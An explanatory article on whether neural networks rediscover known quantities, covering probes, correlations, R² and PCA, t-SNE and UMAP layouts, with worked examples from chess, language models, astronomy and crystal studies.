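# Do neural networks rediscover known quantities? Comparing learned representations with hand-crafted properties

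## What is compared with what

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeated correction, and nobody decides in advance what the intermediate results inside the network will stand for. Even so, researchers working on board games, chemistry and language have found that these results often line up with quantities people had already defined. Standard statistical tools are enough to check for such agreement, but there is more dispute about what it shows.

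AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Stockfish, an older chess engine, judged positions with formulas that its programmers wrote by hand, including one for "mobility", roughly how much room a side's pieces have to move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the numbers inside AlphaZero track Stockfish's mobility score and many other chess concepts.

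### The network

A chess position enters AlphaZero as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. Twelve of them use ones and zeros to mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and others record such things as castling rights. These numbers then pass through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using the weights, and passes on a new list. McGrath and colleagues count 20 layers in AlphaZero, each of which outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. The list a layer outputs for a position is the position's embedding at that layer. It can be pictured as a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions, where positions with similar lists lie close together. The learned representation is the whole mapping from positions to embeddings that training produced.

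After the last layer, two output stages turn the embedding into a probability for every possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The training objective measures the error in these two outputs. It compares the move probabilities with those AlphaZero reached by searching ahead through possible continuations, and the estimated result with the actual result of the self-play game. The training run in this study adjusted the weights a million times to reduce this error.

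"Without supervision" here means that nobody gave the network the quantity as a label or a training target. AlphaZero was trained to predict moves and results, but not mobility. It might still learn to compute something like mobility, because a side whose pieces can move freely tends to win more often, which makes mobility useful for predicting the winner.

### The quantity

Stockfish's definition is explicit enough to work through by hand. In a 2020 version of the code, which Debian archives, the program takes each knight, bishop, rook and queen and counts the squares it attacks inside a "mobility area". That area leaves out squares that enemy pawns control, as well as squares where the side's own king, queen or blocked pawns stand. The program then looks up a bonus. In the middlegame a knight with no available square scores −62 points, a knight with two scores −12, and a knight with eight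 scores 33. Subtracting one side's total from the other's gives the mobility of the position, so if White's only knight has eight squares and Black's has two, the knights contribute 33 − (−12) = 45. (The AlphaZero study took its values from the earlier Stockfish 8, where the exact bonuses may differ.)

Mobility is a hand-crafted quantity that people compute from the input. The position already contains all the information needed to work it out, and no layer can add to that information, a result known as the data processing inequality. But a layer can change the form of the information. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an image with its pixels scrambled, which contains as much information as the original but is far harder to read. For mobility, the question is therefore whether the network has put the information into a form that a simple calculation can read off.

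The formula also reflects someone's judgement that a stuck knight deserves a 62-point penalty. A network could accurately represent how many squares each piece attacks but weight those counts differently, and it would then agree imperfectly with Stockfish despite having the relevant information.

People measure other quantities independently of the input. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed place names to Llama-2, a family of language models, and tested whether the embeddings track latitude and longitude. The name "Los Angeles" does not contain the city's latitude, so if an embedding tracks it, the information must have come from the training text or from hints in the name, such as its language. The band gap of a crystal, which is the energy an electron needs before the material can conduct, is an intermediate case. Laboratories measure it, but it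 depends closely on the atoms and structure that a network receives as input. All these quantities are defined independently of the network, and Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, include that condition in their account of the method.

### Measuring the agreement

Researchers use three procedures. They can plot the embeddings of many inputs in two dimensions and colour each point by the quantity's value. They can compute the correlation between a single embedding coordinate and the quantity. Or they can train a probe, a small separate model, to predict the quantity from the frozen embeddings.

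The invented example below shows how the scores from correlations and probes work. It lists one coordinate of the embedding, x, and the mobility score, y, at five positions. The last column gives the predictions of the best-fitting straight line.

| Position | Coordinate x | Mobility y | Prediction ŷ = 20x − 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 60 |
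| E | 5 | 100 | 80 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

x̄ and ȳ are the means, 3 and 40. The top of the fraction is 200 and the bottom is √(10 × 5,000), or about 223.6, so r is 0.89.

The Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the values and compares only their order. One ranks the positions by x and again by y, and where there are no ties the formula is:

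ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a position's two ranks and n is the number of positions. In the table both rankings are identical, so ρ is exactly 1, although the jump from 40 to 100 spoils the straight line. If C and D exchanged their mobility scores, two positions would each be one rank out and ρ would fall to 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

R² scores predictions. It is the share of the quantity's variance that they account for:

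R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The errors of the line in the table are 10, 0, −10, −20 and 20. Their squares add up to 1,000, compared with 5,000 for always guessing the mean, so R² is 0.8. For a best-fitting line, on the data used to fit it, R² is the square of r. Elsewhere the two can differ widely. Doubling every prediction in the table leaves the correlation with mobility at 0.89 but lowers R² to −1.6, which is much worse than guessing the mean. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the predictions are on the right scale.

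Scoring a line on the points used to fit it is also a problem. A fairer test uses held-out data, meaning inputs that were not used in the fitting. For example, suppose three new positions have coordinates 2, 3 and 4 and mobility scores of 30, 30 and 60. The old line predicts 20, 40 and 60, so the same formula, with the mean of the new scores, gives 1 − 200/600, or about 0.67, instead of 0.8.

A probe that uses one coordinate scores only modestly better on the data it was fitted to than on new data. With 16,384 coordinates, overfitting can account for the whole score, because a linear formula with that many coefficients can usually reproduce 16,384 values exactly, even random ones. McGrath and colleagues therefore removed duplicates, fitted their probes for quantities like mobility on 100,000 positions, chose the settings on another 30,000 and reported scores on a further 30,000. Information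 can also leak between the splits when they share a creator, since a probe could learn the dates that go with a familiar name. When Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether embeddings track the release dates of songs, films and books, they kept all of each creator's works on the same side of the split.

### Four claims

Suppose the held-out score turns out high. Four different claims are then in play, and they need different evidence.

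The weakest claim is that the quantity is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the embeddings of new inputs. How much this shows depends on the probe. Ivanova and colleagues explain the problem using what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough model could identify objects from the retina's signals, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. Decodability also comes in degrees, and no value of R² marks the point where a concept becomes present.

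The stronger claim that training made the quantity more decodable requires comparing the trained network with either the raw input or an identical network whose weights are still random. For example, a probe recovers the number of pieces on the board at every layer of AlphaZero and at every stage of training, because the count is so easy to read from the input grids. A perfect score for piece count is therefore no evidence of learning.

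Another claim is that the network uses the quantity, meaning that its output depends on it. Embeddings can contain information that later layers never use. They can also contain a confound. A side with more pieces usually attacks more squares, so a probe might predict mobility fairly well by detecting which side is ahead in material. To separate these possibilities, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change the embedding and check whether the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support.

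The strongest claim is that the network understands the quantity. There is no agreed test for this, partly because writers mean different things by "understands". Some mean that the network has a coherent internal model of whatever produced the data, rather than a large stock of correlations. Others require the network to apply the quantity correctly in situations unlike those it trained on.

Evidence that a quantity can be decoded from a model can easily lead to a conclusion that the model understands it. This happened in the first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, from October 2023, although they were careful for most of it. Using a dataset of 39,585 place names, they trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations of the largest Llama-2 model, with a held-out R² of 0.911. They stated that this did not imply that the model uses the information. They also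 noted that the model might encode only which country a place is in, while the probe learned the coordinates of each country. To test this, they refitted the probes with whole countries left out. The error for places in those countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes put the countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

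They then searched for individual neurons (single units of the network) whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some whose response varied with a place's location, and took these as very strong evidence that the model uses the features. But a neuron can track location without affecting what the model writes, and this part of the study did not test for an effect by changing activations. In the discussion section, they left causal tests to future work and noted that the models had trouble with basic questions about spatial relations unless they reasoned in several steps. Yet they concluded in the abstract that language models learn "literal world models". The linearly decodable map is interesting, especially given the tests with missing countries, but it falls well short of supporting that conclusion.

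### Why people want to know

One motive for these comparisons is trust. A scientist who relies on a network to predict the properties of new materials wants some sign that it has learned chemistry and not a quirk of the dataset. Embeddings that track a known chemical quantity look like such a sign, but they offer limited reassurance until someone shows that the predictions depend on that quantity. Barez and colleagues similarly advise against judging an AI system safe based on probing results.

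Others hope to learn from systems that outperform people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) treat human and machine knowledge as overlapping sets and look for the part that only the machine has. They extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero and showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what the network has learned.

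A more basic worry is whether human concepts are adequate for describing what networks do. If they are not, McGrath and colleagues argue, people will struggle to follow even a faithful explanation of a network's decisions. Self-play chess is a demanding test because the network learns without human games or labels that could have supplied the concepts. But a search that starts from a list of known quantities can only find quantities on that list, a limitation that Schut and colleagues criticize in most work in the field. If every quantity on the list scored badly, the network might have found something better, or the probe might have been too weak to detect what was there.

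## Colouring a two-dimensional layout

An algorithm arranges the embeddings on a page using only the embeddings, and researchers then colour each point by a known quantity. Because the layout doesn't depend on a list of known quantities, it can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to test for, which makes it a natural first step. It is also the weakest of the three procedures for measuring agreement, because it reduces each embedding, which may contain thousands of numbers, to two. Its value therefore depends on what information the algorithm keeps.

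### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It first subtracts the mean embedding from every embedding, which centres the points on zero. The first component is the direction along which the points are most spread out, and the second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to it. A point's positions along these two directions become its coordinates on the page. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review of layout methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, that no other linear projection onto two dimensions keeps more of the variance. The earliest such picture they found is from 1960 and shows measurements of 48 turtle shells.

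A PCA projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so two points that are far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the full space. Points that overlap in the plot may still be far apart along a direction that PCA dropped.

A direction that PCA drops can matter even if it holds very little variance. Suppose an embedding has three unrelated coordinates with variances of 100, 50 and 1, and the quantity of interest equals the third. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the first two, which hold over 99% of the variance. The colours will be thoroughly mixed, but a linear probe on the full embedding would predict the quantity with an R² of 1.

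### t-SNE and UMAP

Two newer methods, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), are designed to keep neighbours together and give little weight to longer distances.

t-SNE begins by turning distances between embeddings into similarities, using a bell-shaped curve around each point. Before rescaling, two embeddings one curve-width apart have a similarity of 0.61, two widths apart 0.14, and five widths apart about 0.000004. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point, and the algorithm widens or narrows each curve to match. It then moves the points around the page to make a single number as small as possible. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, write that number as

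−2 Σ v_ij log w_ij + log Σ w_kl, with w_ij = 1 / (1 + d_ij²)

where v_ij is the similarity of two embeddings and d_ij is their distance on the page. The first sum counts each pair once and the second counts it in both orders. The first term falls when similar pairs move closer together, and the second falls when points in general move apart. But a pair five widths apart and a pair fifty widths apart both have a similarity of almost zero, so exchanging them would hardly change the total. The gap between two distant clusters on the page therefore carries little information about how far apart they are in the embedding.

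UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. The link to the nearest has weight 1, and the other weights fall off with distance at a rate that makes all k weights add up to log₂ k. With k = 4 the total is 2, so a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives them weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A point in a sparse region, with neighbours at 10, 20, 30 and 40, gives them the same weights. UMAP therefore discards most differences in density before it places any points, and t-SNE loses them in a similar way when it adjusts the width of each curve.

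The algorithm next makes a rough layout from the graph and refines it by repeatedly pulling linked pairs together and pushing points away from others picked at random. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack, so the compactness of a cluster is partly the user's choice. In *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, Yang (2026) connects this procedure to spectral clustering, an older method that groups points by splitting a graph where its links are weak. The pulling part of UMAP matches the older method's objective exactly if a bell-shaped curve replaces UMAP's own, and approximately otherwise. The layout therefore mainly shows the structure of the neighbour graph, with fine local detail when k is small and a smoother, broader view as k increases.

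Perplexity has a comparable effect in t-SNE. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions. At a perplexity of 5, the layout broke into many small clumps that did not exist in the data. At 50, it showed two clusters with almost none of the original overlap.

### What the colours suggest

If the colour changes steadily across the page, nearby embeddings probably have similar values of the quantity, and the quantity, or something correlated with it, accounts for a good part of the arrangement. Separate patches of single colours suggest that the embeddings are grouped by category. If the colours are mixed, the quantity does not determine which points are neighbours on the page, although the PCA example shows that it may still be present in the embedding.

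*UNATE* (2026), a paper on predicting the properties of crystals, has a typical picture with patches. The researchers trained a network on crystals without property labels, averaged its 128-number embeddings for each chemical element, laid out the averages with t-SNE and coloured them by chemical family. Transition metals gathered in the upper left, lanthanides in the lower centre and reactive non-metals towards the upper right. The researchers concluded that the embeddings capture meaningful chemistry and that this leads to better predictions. The patches are decent evidence for the first claim but no evidence for the second, because nothing in the layout connects the families to the predictions.

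### Galaxies, synapses and bodies

Astronomers use redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light towards longer wavelengths, to work out how far away the galaxy is. In *Optimizing Deep Learning Photometric Redshifts for the Roman Space Telescope with HST/CANDELS*, Khederlarian, Andrews and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate redshift from images, and used Hubble pictures as a stand-in for Roman's. One of their networks learned by comparing copies of galaxy images that they had flipped, rotated, shifted and made noisier. It was trained to give copies of the same galaxy similar embeddings and different galaxies different ones. This training used no labels for brightness, colour or redshift.

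A UMAP layout of the 128-number embeddings of about 20,000 galaxies used 50 neighbours, a minimum distance of 0.2 and the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Magnitude, the astronomers' measure of brightness, changed steadily around an arc, and apparent size increased outwards. The galaxies' own colours showed no such order, with blue galaxies next to yellow and red ones. Redshift was orderly only below about 0.3.

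Khederlarian and colleagues suggest that brightness and shape were enough to tell the galaxies apart, so encoding colour would have helped the network little in training. The network's later performance fits this account. After further training on redshift labels, its redshift estimates were badly wrong for 14.6% of the test galaxies brighter than magnitude 25, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on redshift from the start. The brightness gradient is a less impressive discovery because brightness, like the piece count in chess, is easy to read from the input.

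The team then trained a second network, PITA, to predict three colours and the magnitude of every galaxy, and the redshift where available. Its layout has smooth gradients in all of these quantities, but the network did not rediscover them, because it was trained to predict them. The layout also has a gradient in size, which was never a target, so this gradient is better evidence of what the network learned by itself. Colour rises and falls across the layout instead of changing in one direction. Khederlarian and colleagues found a steadier trend in a three-dimensional UMAP and attributed the reversal to reducing the representation to two dimensions.

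Shetty and Huang (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Synapse Types from EM Images*, report a negative result. They used electron-microscope images of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, from a fruit fly's brain. Under a rule of thumb called Dale's principle, all the synapses of one neuron release the same neurotransmitter, or chemical messenger, so they trained a network to give similar embeddings to synapses from the same fragment of a neuron. They hoped that the embeddings would group by neurotransmitter, but saw no such grouping when they coloured a UMAP of the network's second-to-last layer by neurotransmitter. Each neurotransmitter did have its own patch in a comparison layout from a classifier trained on neurotransmitter labels.

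The comparison is uneven because the second layout shows the classifier's output, not an earlier layer. Shetty and Huang also report no test in the full space and no UMAP settings. They describe their layout as showing the "two most significant feature axes", which would be correct for PCA, but UMAP's axes have no order of importance. The neurotransmitter could still be decodable from the embeddings. Layouts are good for finding new questions, though, and this one contains several distinct clumps that nobody had predicted. Shetty and Huang leave open which features of the synapses set the clumps apart.

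A study of body composition shows why a panel for the raw input is useful. Drenska, Lemoine and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware State-Adaptive p-Dirichlet Graph Neural Regression for Non-Invasive Body-Composition Estimation*, had 43 body measurements for each of 515 people, and scans that gave the lean mass of their arms and legs. They drew one UMAP of the raw measurements and two of learned embeddings, and coloured all three by lean mass on the same scale. The embeddings came from two autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it.

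All three pictures show a broad lean-mass gradient. Since the raw measurements include weight and limb volume, the gradient in the learned embeddings shows at most that the networks preserved it. One autoencoder was also trained to predict body composition, so Drenska and colleagues say that its layout is not an independent, unsupervised validation of any subgroups. When they used MAPPER, a method that summarises data as a graph of overlapping clusters, the gradient largely disappeared.

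The similar gradients also did not reflect differences in usefulness. Drenska and colleagues predicted lean mass for men and women together by linking people with similar measurements or embeddings. With unweighted distances, the relative error was 7.53% for the raw measurements, 8.08% for the partly supervised embeddings and 9.85% for the unsupervised ones.

### Gaps, sizes and densities

People naturally read a layout like a map, taking wide gaps for large differences and tight clusters for uniform groups. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers make this mistake. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of tools for exploring data by eye, and compared each paper's task with what its layout method preserves. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31.

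Jeon and colleagues concluded from earlier tests that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. They found PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to make distances on the page match those in the full space, better for comparing distances or densities. They also assigned class separability (how far apart the coloured groups lie) to PCA and MDS. This matters when colouring a layout because t-SNE and UMAP can show fairly well whether two colours mix but tend to exaggerate the space between them.

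The papers used t-SNE and UMAP for every kind of task. Some 44% gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all left out the settings, so Jeon and colleagues had to judge each paper by its method and task alone. These figures involve judgement, as the two coders agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. Around half the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse, so the problem is not limited to the newer methods.

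Even a gap between clusters can be an artefact. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped distribution in three dimensions, and UMAP split them into separate groups. Each new simulation gave a different picture. Irizarry also applied UMAP to genetic data from African Americans, Puerto Ricans and people from Britain, Spain and Nigeria. The two American populations appeared as distinct clusters, whereas PCA placed them along a continuum between the European and West African groups, as expected from their mixed ancestry.

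Liu and colleagues show how such gaps arise in t-SNE. They moved an extra point in a straight line between the centres of their two overlapping clouds. The point's best position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way across. An intermediate input can therefore look like a clear member of one group.

### Choosing after looking

Making a layout involves many choices, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the colours can unintentionally make the layout match the quantity. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use these methods. Five had trouble choosing a final picture because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five did not know how to choose the settings properly. A researcher who tries six perplexities and publishes the layout with the smoothest gradient has used the quantity to help choose the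 layout that is supposed to be evidence for it.

The same applies to the choice of panels. Suppose an unrelated quantity has a 5% chance of looking organised to a reader hoping to see a pattern. Among 20 such independent quantities, the chance that at least one looks organised is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the best panel cannot account for the other 19.

Researchers also have to choose a colour scale. In the earlier example with five chess positions, four mobility scores lay between 10 and 40 and the fifth was 100. On an even scale from 10 to 100, the first four fall in the bottom third of the colours and look much alike. Colouring by rank makes those four easier to tell apart, but it also makes the outlier look ordinary. Either scale is defensible if the researcher fixes it beforehand and uses it in every panel, as Drenska and colleagues did across their three representations.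 Drawing order also matters in a crowded plot, because later points cover earlier ones.

### The elephant

These methods are most sharply disputed in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and lay the cells out in two dimensions. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, argued that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP pictures are arbitrary. They built Picasso, a network that forces data into any outline the user chooses, such as an elephant. They compared the elephant layout with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on three datasets, using one measure for distances between cell types and another for the spread within them. PCA did best, and the elephant layout did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

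Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the comparison and got the same result. They objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve, and added four other measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-class correlation (Chari and Pachter) | Whether distances between the centres of cell types survive | PCA best; elephant similar to or better than t-SNE and UMAP |
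| Intra-class correlation (Chari and Pachter) | Whether the spread within each cell type survives | Same pattern |
| Neighbour accuracy (Lause and colleagues) | How well the 10 nearest cells on the page indicate a cell's type | t-SNE and UMAP above 90%; PCA and elephant below 62% |
| Neighbour recall | How many of the 10 nearest cells on the page are also among the nearest in the full space | t-SNE and UMAP above 15%; PCA and elephant below 5%; all below 40% |
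| Silhouette coefficient | How compact and well separated the cell types are on the page | t-SNE and UMAP higher by more than 0.3 |
| Adjusted mutual information | How well clusters on the page match the cell types | t-SNE and UMAP higher by more than 0.25 |

The cell-type labels in this reply came from clustering the same kind of data, which could favour methods that produce clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types and reached the same conclusions. Their argument about the elephant is the stronger one, because a layout that keeps cells of one type together is not arbitrary. Chari and Pachter's result about distances still stands, and both sides accept that the pictures distort distances and that nobody should base quantitative analysis on them. They disagree about using these methods for exploration, which Lause and colleagues recommend and Chari and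 Pachter consider counter-productive.

Another finding in the reply is that the silhouette coefficient was much higher in the two-dimensional layout than in the original space of gene measurements, so the layout separated the cell types better than the data did. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions, and that preserving them may be undesirable. That is reasonable for finding cell types. But for studying how a network arranges its inputs, the extra separation is an error, because the network's later layers use the full embedding, not the layout.

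Kobak also co-wrote de Bodt and colleagues' review, which recommends using layouts to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. One of its examples is a map of paper abstracts that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. Critics have compared layouts to reading tea leaves, and the review replies that clustering algorithms also involve subjective choices but attract less criticism. It attributes the difference to the immediacy of pictures, which are hard to disbelieve once seen.

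### Scores for unreliable points

Some distortions can be detected without knowing the true groups. Liu and colleagues propose two scores for each point in a layout. The perturbation score measures how far the point moves in the layout after a moderate change to its embedding. A high score suggests that the point sits near a jump like the one between the two clouds, so it may not belong to the cluster it appears in. The singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes, and high scores scattered across the layout are a sign of false fragments.

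One test of the perturbation score used a network that classifies photographs into ten categories. The network also received pictures of textures, which belong to none of these categories, and t-SNE laid out the embeddings at a perplexity of 100. Some textures landed inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars, although they had a mixed character in the full embedding. The score detected these textures with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a misplaced texture scored higher than a genuine member of the cluster about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. The score is useful as a warning, but it misses too many misplaced points to show that a layout is reliable.

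The singularity score helps researchers choose the perplexity. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores drop quickly and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a value near the bend. Competing tools give different values. For one mouse brain dataset, the singularity score gave a perplexity of 95, DynamicViz gave 10, EMBEDR gave 145, and scDEED gave 10 or 145 depending on which of its two rules was used. Automatic selection still stops researchers from choosing the perplexity by colour, provided they choose the tool beforehand.

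### Checks in the full space

The most direct remedy is to measure organisation in the embedding and use the picture only as an illustration. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, do this for networks trained on energies and forces in crystals, and use UMAP only for visual inspection. They call a property geometrically organised if nearby embeddings have similar values of it. A property can be decodable without being geometrically organised, because a probe can learn to rely on a few coordinates that hardly affect distances.

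For categories, the usual measure is nearest-neighbour purity. One finds the k nearest neighbours of each input in the full embedding, takes the share with the same label, and averages over all inputs. Common labels produce high purity by luck, so a correction is necessary:

corrected purity = (purity − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance here is the probability that two randomly chosen inputs have the same label. If 60% of crystals are metals and 40% are insulators, chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A purity of 0.76 then becomes (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect purity.

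For continuous quantities, the local variance ratio (LVR) compares the variance among an input's neighbours with the variance in the whole dataset:

LVR = average variance within neighbourhoods / overall variance

If mobility has an overall variance of 400 and an average variance of 100 within neighbourhoods, the LVR is 0.25. Stepurko and Laulainen report 1 − LVR, here 0.75, so that higher values mean better organisation. A score near zero means neighbours differ about as much as randomly chosen inputs.

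Cluster agreement is a more demanding test. One runs a clustering algorithm on the full embeddings without the labels and compares its groups with the known categories. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this by counting pairs of inputs:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a category. E is the value of S expected by chance, and M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a category. Suppose there are six crystals, three cubic and three hexagonal, and the algorithm puts two of the cubic ones in one cluster and the other four crystals in a second. One pair in the first cluster and three in the second share a category, so S is 4. Of the 15 possible pairs, 7 share a cluster and 6 share a category, so E = 7 × 6/15 = 2.8 and M = 6.5. The ARI is (S − E)/(M − E) = 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32. Perfect agreement gives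 an ARI of 1, and chance gives about 0.

*Model Agnostic Graph Prompt Learning for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) reports a clustering score alongside its layout. Its PCA plot of learned vectors for whole crystals shows patches that match the crystal systems, the seven basic classes of crystal symmetry. A clustering algorithm applied to the vectors agreed with those classes at an ARI of 0.75, which makes the patches much more credible. The researchers set the algorithm to find seven groups, though, so the test took the number of classes as given.

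Embeddings can be organised by a quantity and still have a low ARI, because embeddings that vary smoothly with the quantity may have no gaps at which to divide them. Stepurko and Laulainen found that a crystal's neighbours predicted most properties well, although the crystals formed no distinct clusters by property.

All these scores should be compared with a null, the scores expected if the layout were unrelated to the quantity. The simplest way to get one is to shuffle the colours by keeping every embedding in place, randomly reassigning the quantity's values, and recomputing the score. If none of 999 shuffles matches the real score, the probability of doing so well by chance is about 1 in 1,000. A researcher can also test the picture itself by hiding the real layout among 19 copies with shuffled colours and asking a colleague who has not seen it to pick the odd one out. A random guess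 would be right one time in 20.

Shuffling must account for how the data were generated. Successive positions from one chess game have similar embeddings and similar mobility, so an ordinary shuffle makes even a trivial pattern look remarkable. Taking neighbours only from other games avoids this problem. However, no shuffle can distinguish patterns produced by training from those already in the input. The lean-mass gradient in Drenska and colleagues' raw measurements would probably pass the test as easily as the gradients in their learned embeddings.

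## Correlating single coordinates with named quantities

Unlike a layout, a correlation table keeps all the dimensions of the embedding, but it considers them one at a time. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record every coordinate and every quantity, and compute a Pearson or Spearman correlation for each pair. They then read off the strongest cells. This invented table covers three coordinates of a chess network:

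| Coordinate | Mobility | Material balance | King safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

Coordinate 1 would be labeled "mobility" and coordinate 2 "king safety", while coordinate 3 would get no label. A minus sign doesn't rule out a label, because it only means that the coordinate falls as the quantity rises. The label for coordinate 1 is doubtful because the coordinate correlates nearly as strongly with material balance, which is common when two quantities correlate with each other.

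Real tables are much larger. AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind network, summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, correlated each of these coordinates with 26 environmental variables across the contiguous United States, for a table of 1,664 cells. Rahman labelled each coordinate with the variable that had the highest absolute Spearman correlation. Coordinate A57, for example, correlates with annual precipitation at 0.78. Rahman then gave the labels to a language model that answers questions about places, along with the rule that higher A57 values indicate wetter climates.

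This is useful to people who work with the embeddings, but it is only partly a rediscovery. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) reports that AlphaEarth was trained partly to reconstruct elevation maps, land temperatures and a climate dataset. Several of the 26 variables were therefore close to training targets.

A coordinate's label also depends on which quantities it is compared with. Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, compared AlphaEarth coordinates at 100 British sites with elevation and nine types of land cover. Together, these ten quantities accounted for only 46% of a coordinate's variance on average. Coordinate 47 was positive along the northern edges of woods and negative along the southern edges. A pixel-by-pixel correlation with tree cover would mostly miss this pattern, because it depends on where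 the trees are relative to the pixel. Van der Plas and colleagues found it by averaging the land-cover maps around each pixel, weighted by the coordinate's value at that pixel.

### Chance findings

The p-value of a correlation is the probability of getting one at least as strong if the coordinate and the quantity are unrelated. With 100 independent inputs, any correlation beyond about ±0.20 has a p-value below 0.05.

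Suppose a network has 256 independent coordinates, and a researcher gives each of 100 inputs a random number as its "quantity". About 13 coordinates (256 × 0.05) will correlate with it significantly at the 0.05 level, and the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.30. With 20 such quantities, about 256 of the 5,120 correlations will pass the same test, and the strongest will typically be near 0.38. On its own, a correlation of 0.38 has a p-value of about 0.0001, so a reader who sees only that result will probably find it convincing.

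The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 5,120 cells, the threshold becomes 0.05/5,120, or about 0.00001, and a correlation must exceed about 0.43 to pass. This keeps the chance of any false finding in the table at 5% or less, but the test will usually miss a real correlation of 0.3. Using more inputs is the best remedy, because with 10,000 of them a correlation only has to exceed about 0.04.

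A more lenient correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those that pass. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a higher threshold than the last. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and five above 0.2. For a 5% rate, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005 from 0.005 to 0.050. The fourth p-value is the last to fall below its threshold, so the first four findings pass. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni. Controlling the false discovery rate is suitable for choosing candidates for further testing, but a claim about one particular coordinate needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

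Coordinates are rarely independent of one another, however. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, measured this with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If all 64 components had the same variance, PR would be 64, and if one component had all of it, PR would be 1. For AlphaEarth they found 13.3. The average number of false findings is still 5% of the cells, but they now come in clumps, so a meaningless quantity may match no coordinates or a dozen. A dozen matches are then much weaker evidence than they seem. Bonferroni remains valid but is stricter than necessary. The shuffling test for layouts works here too: the real table's strongest cell should beat the strongest cell of at least 95% of the shuffled tables.

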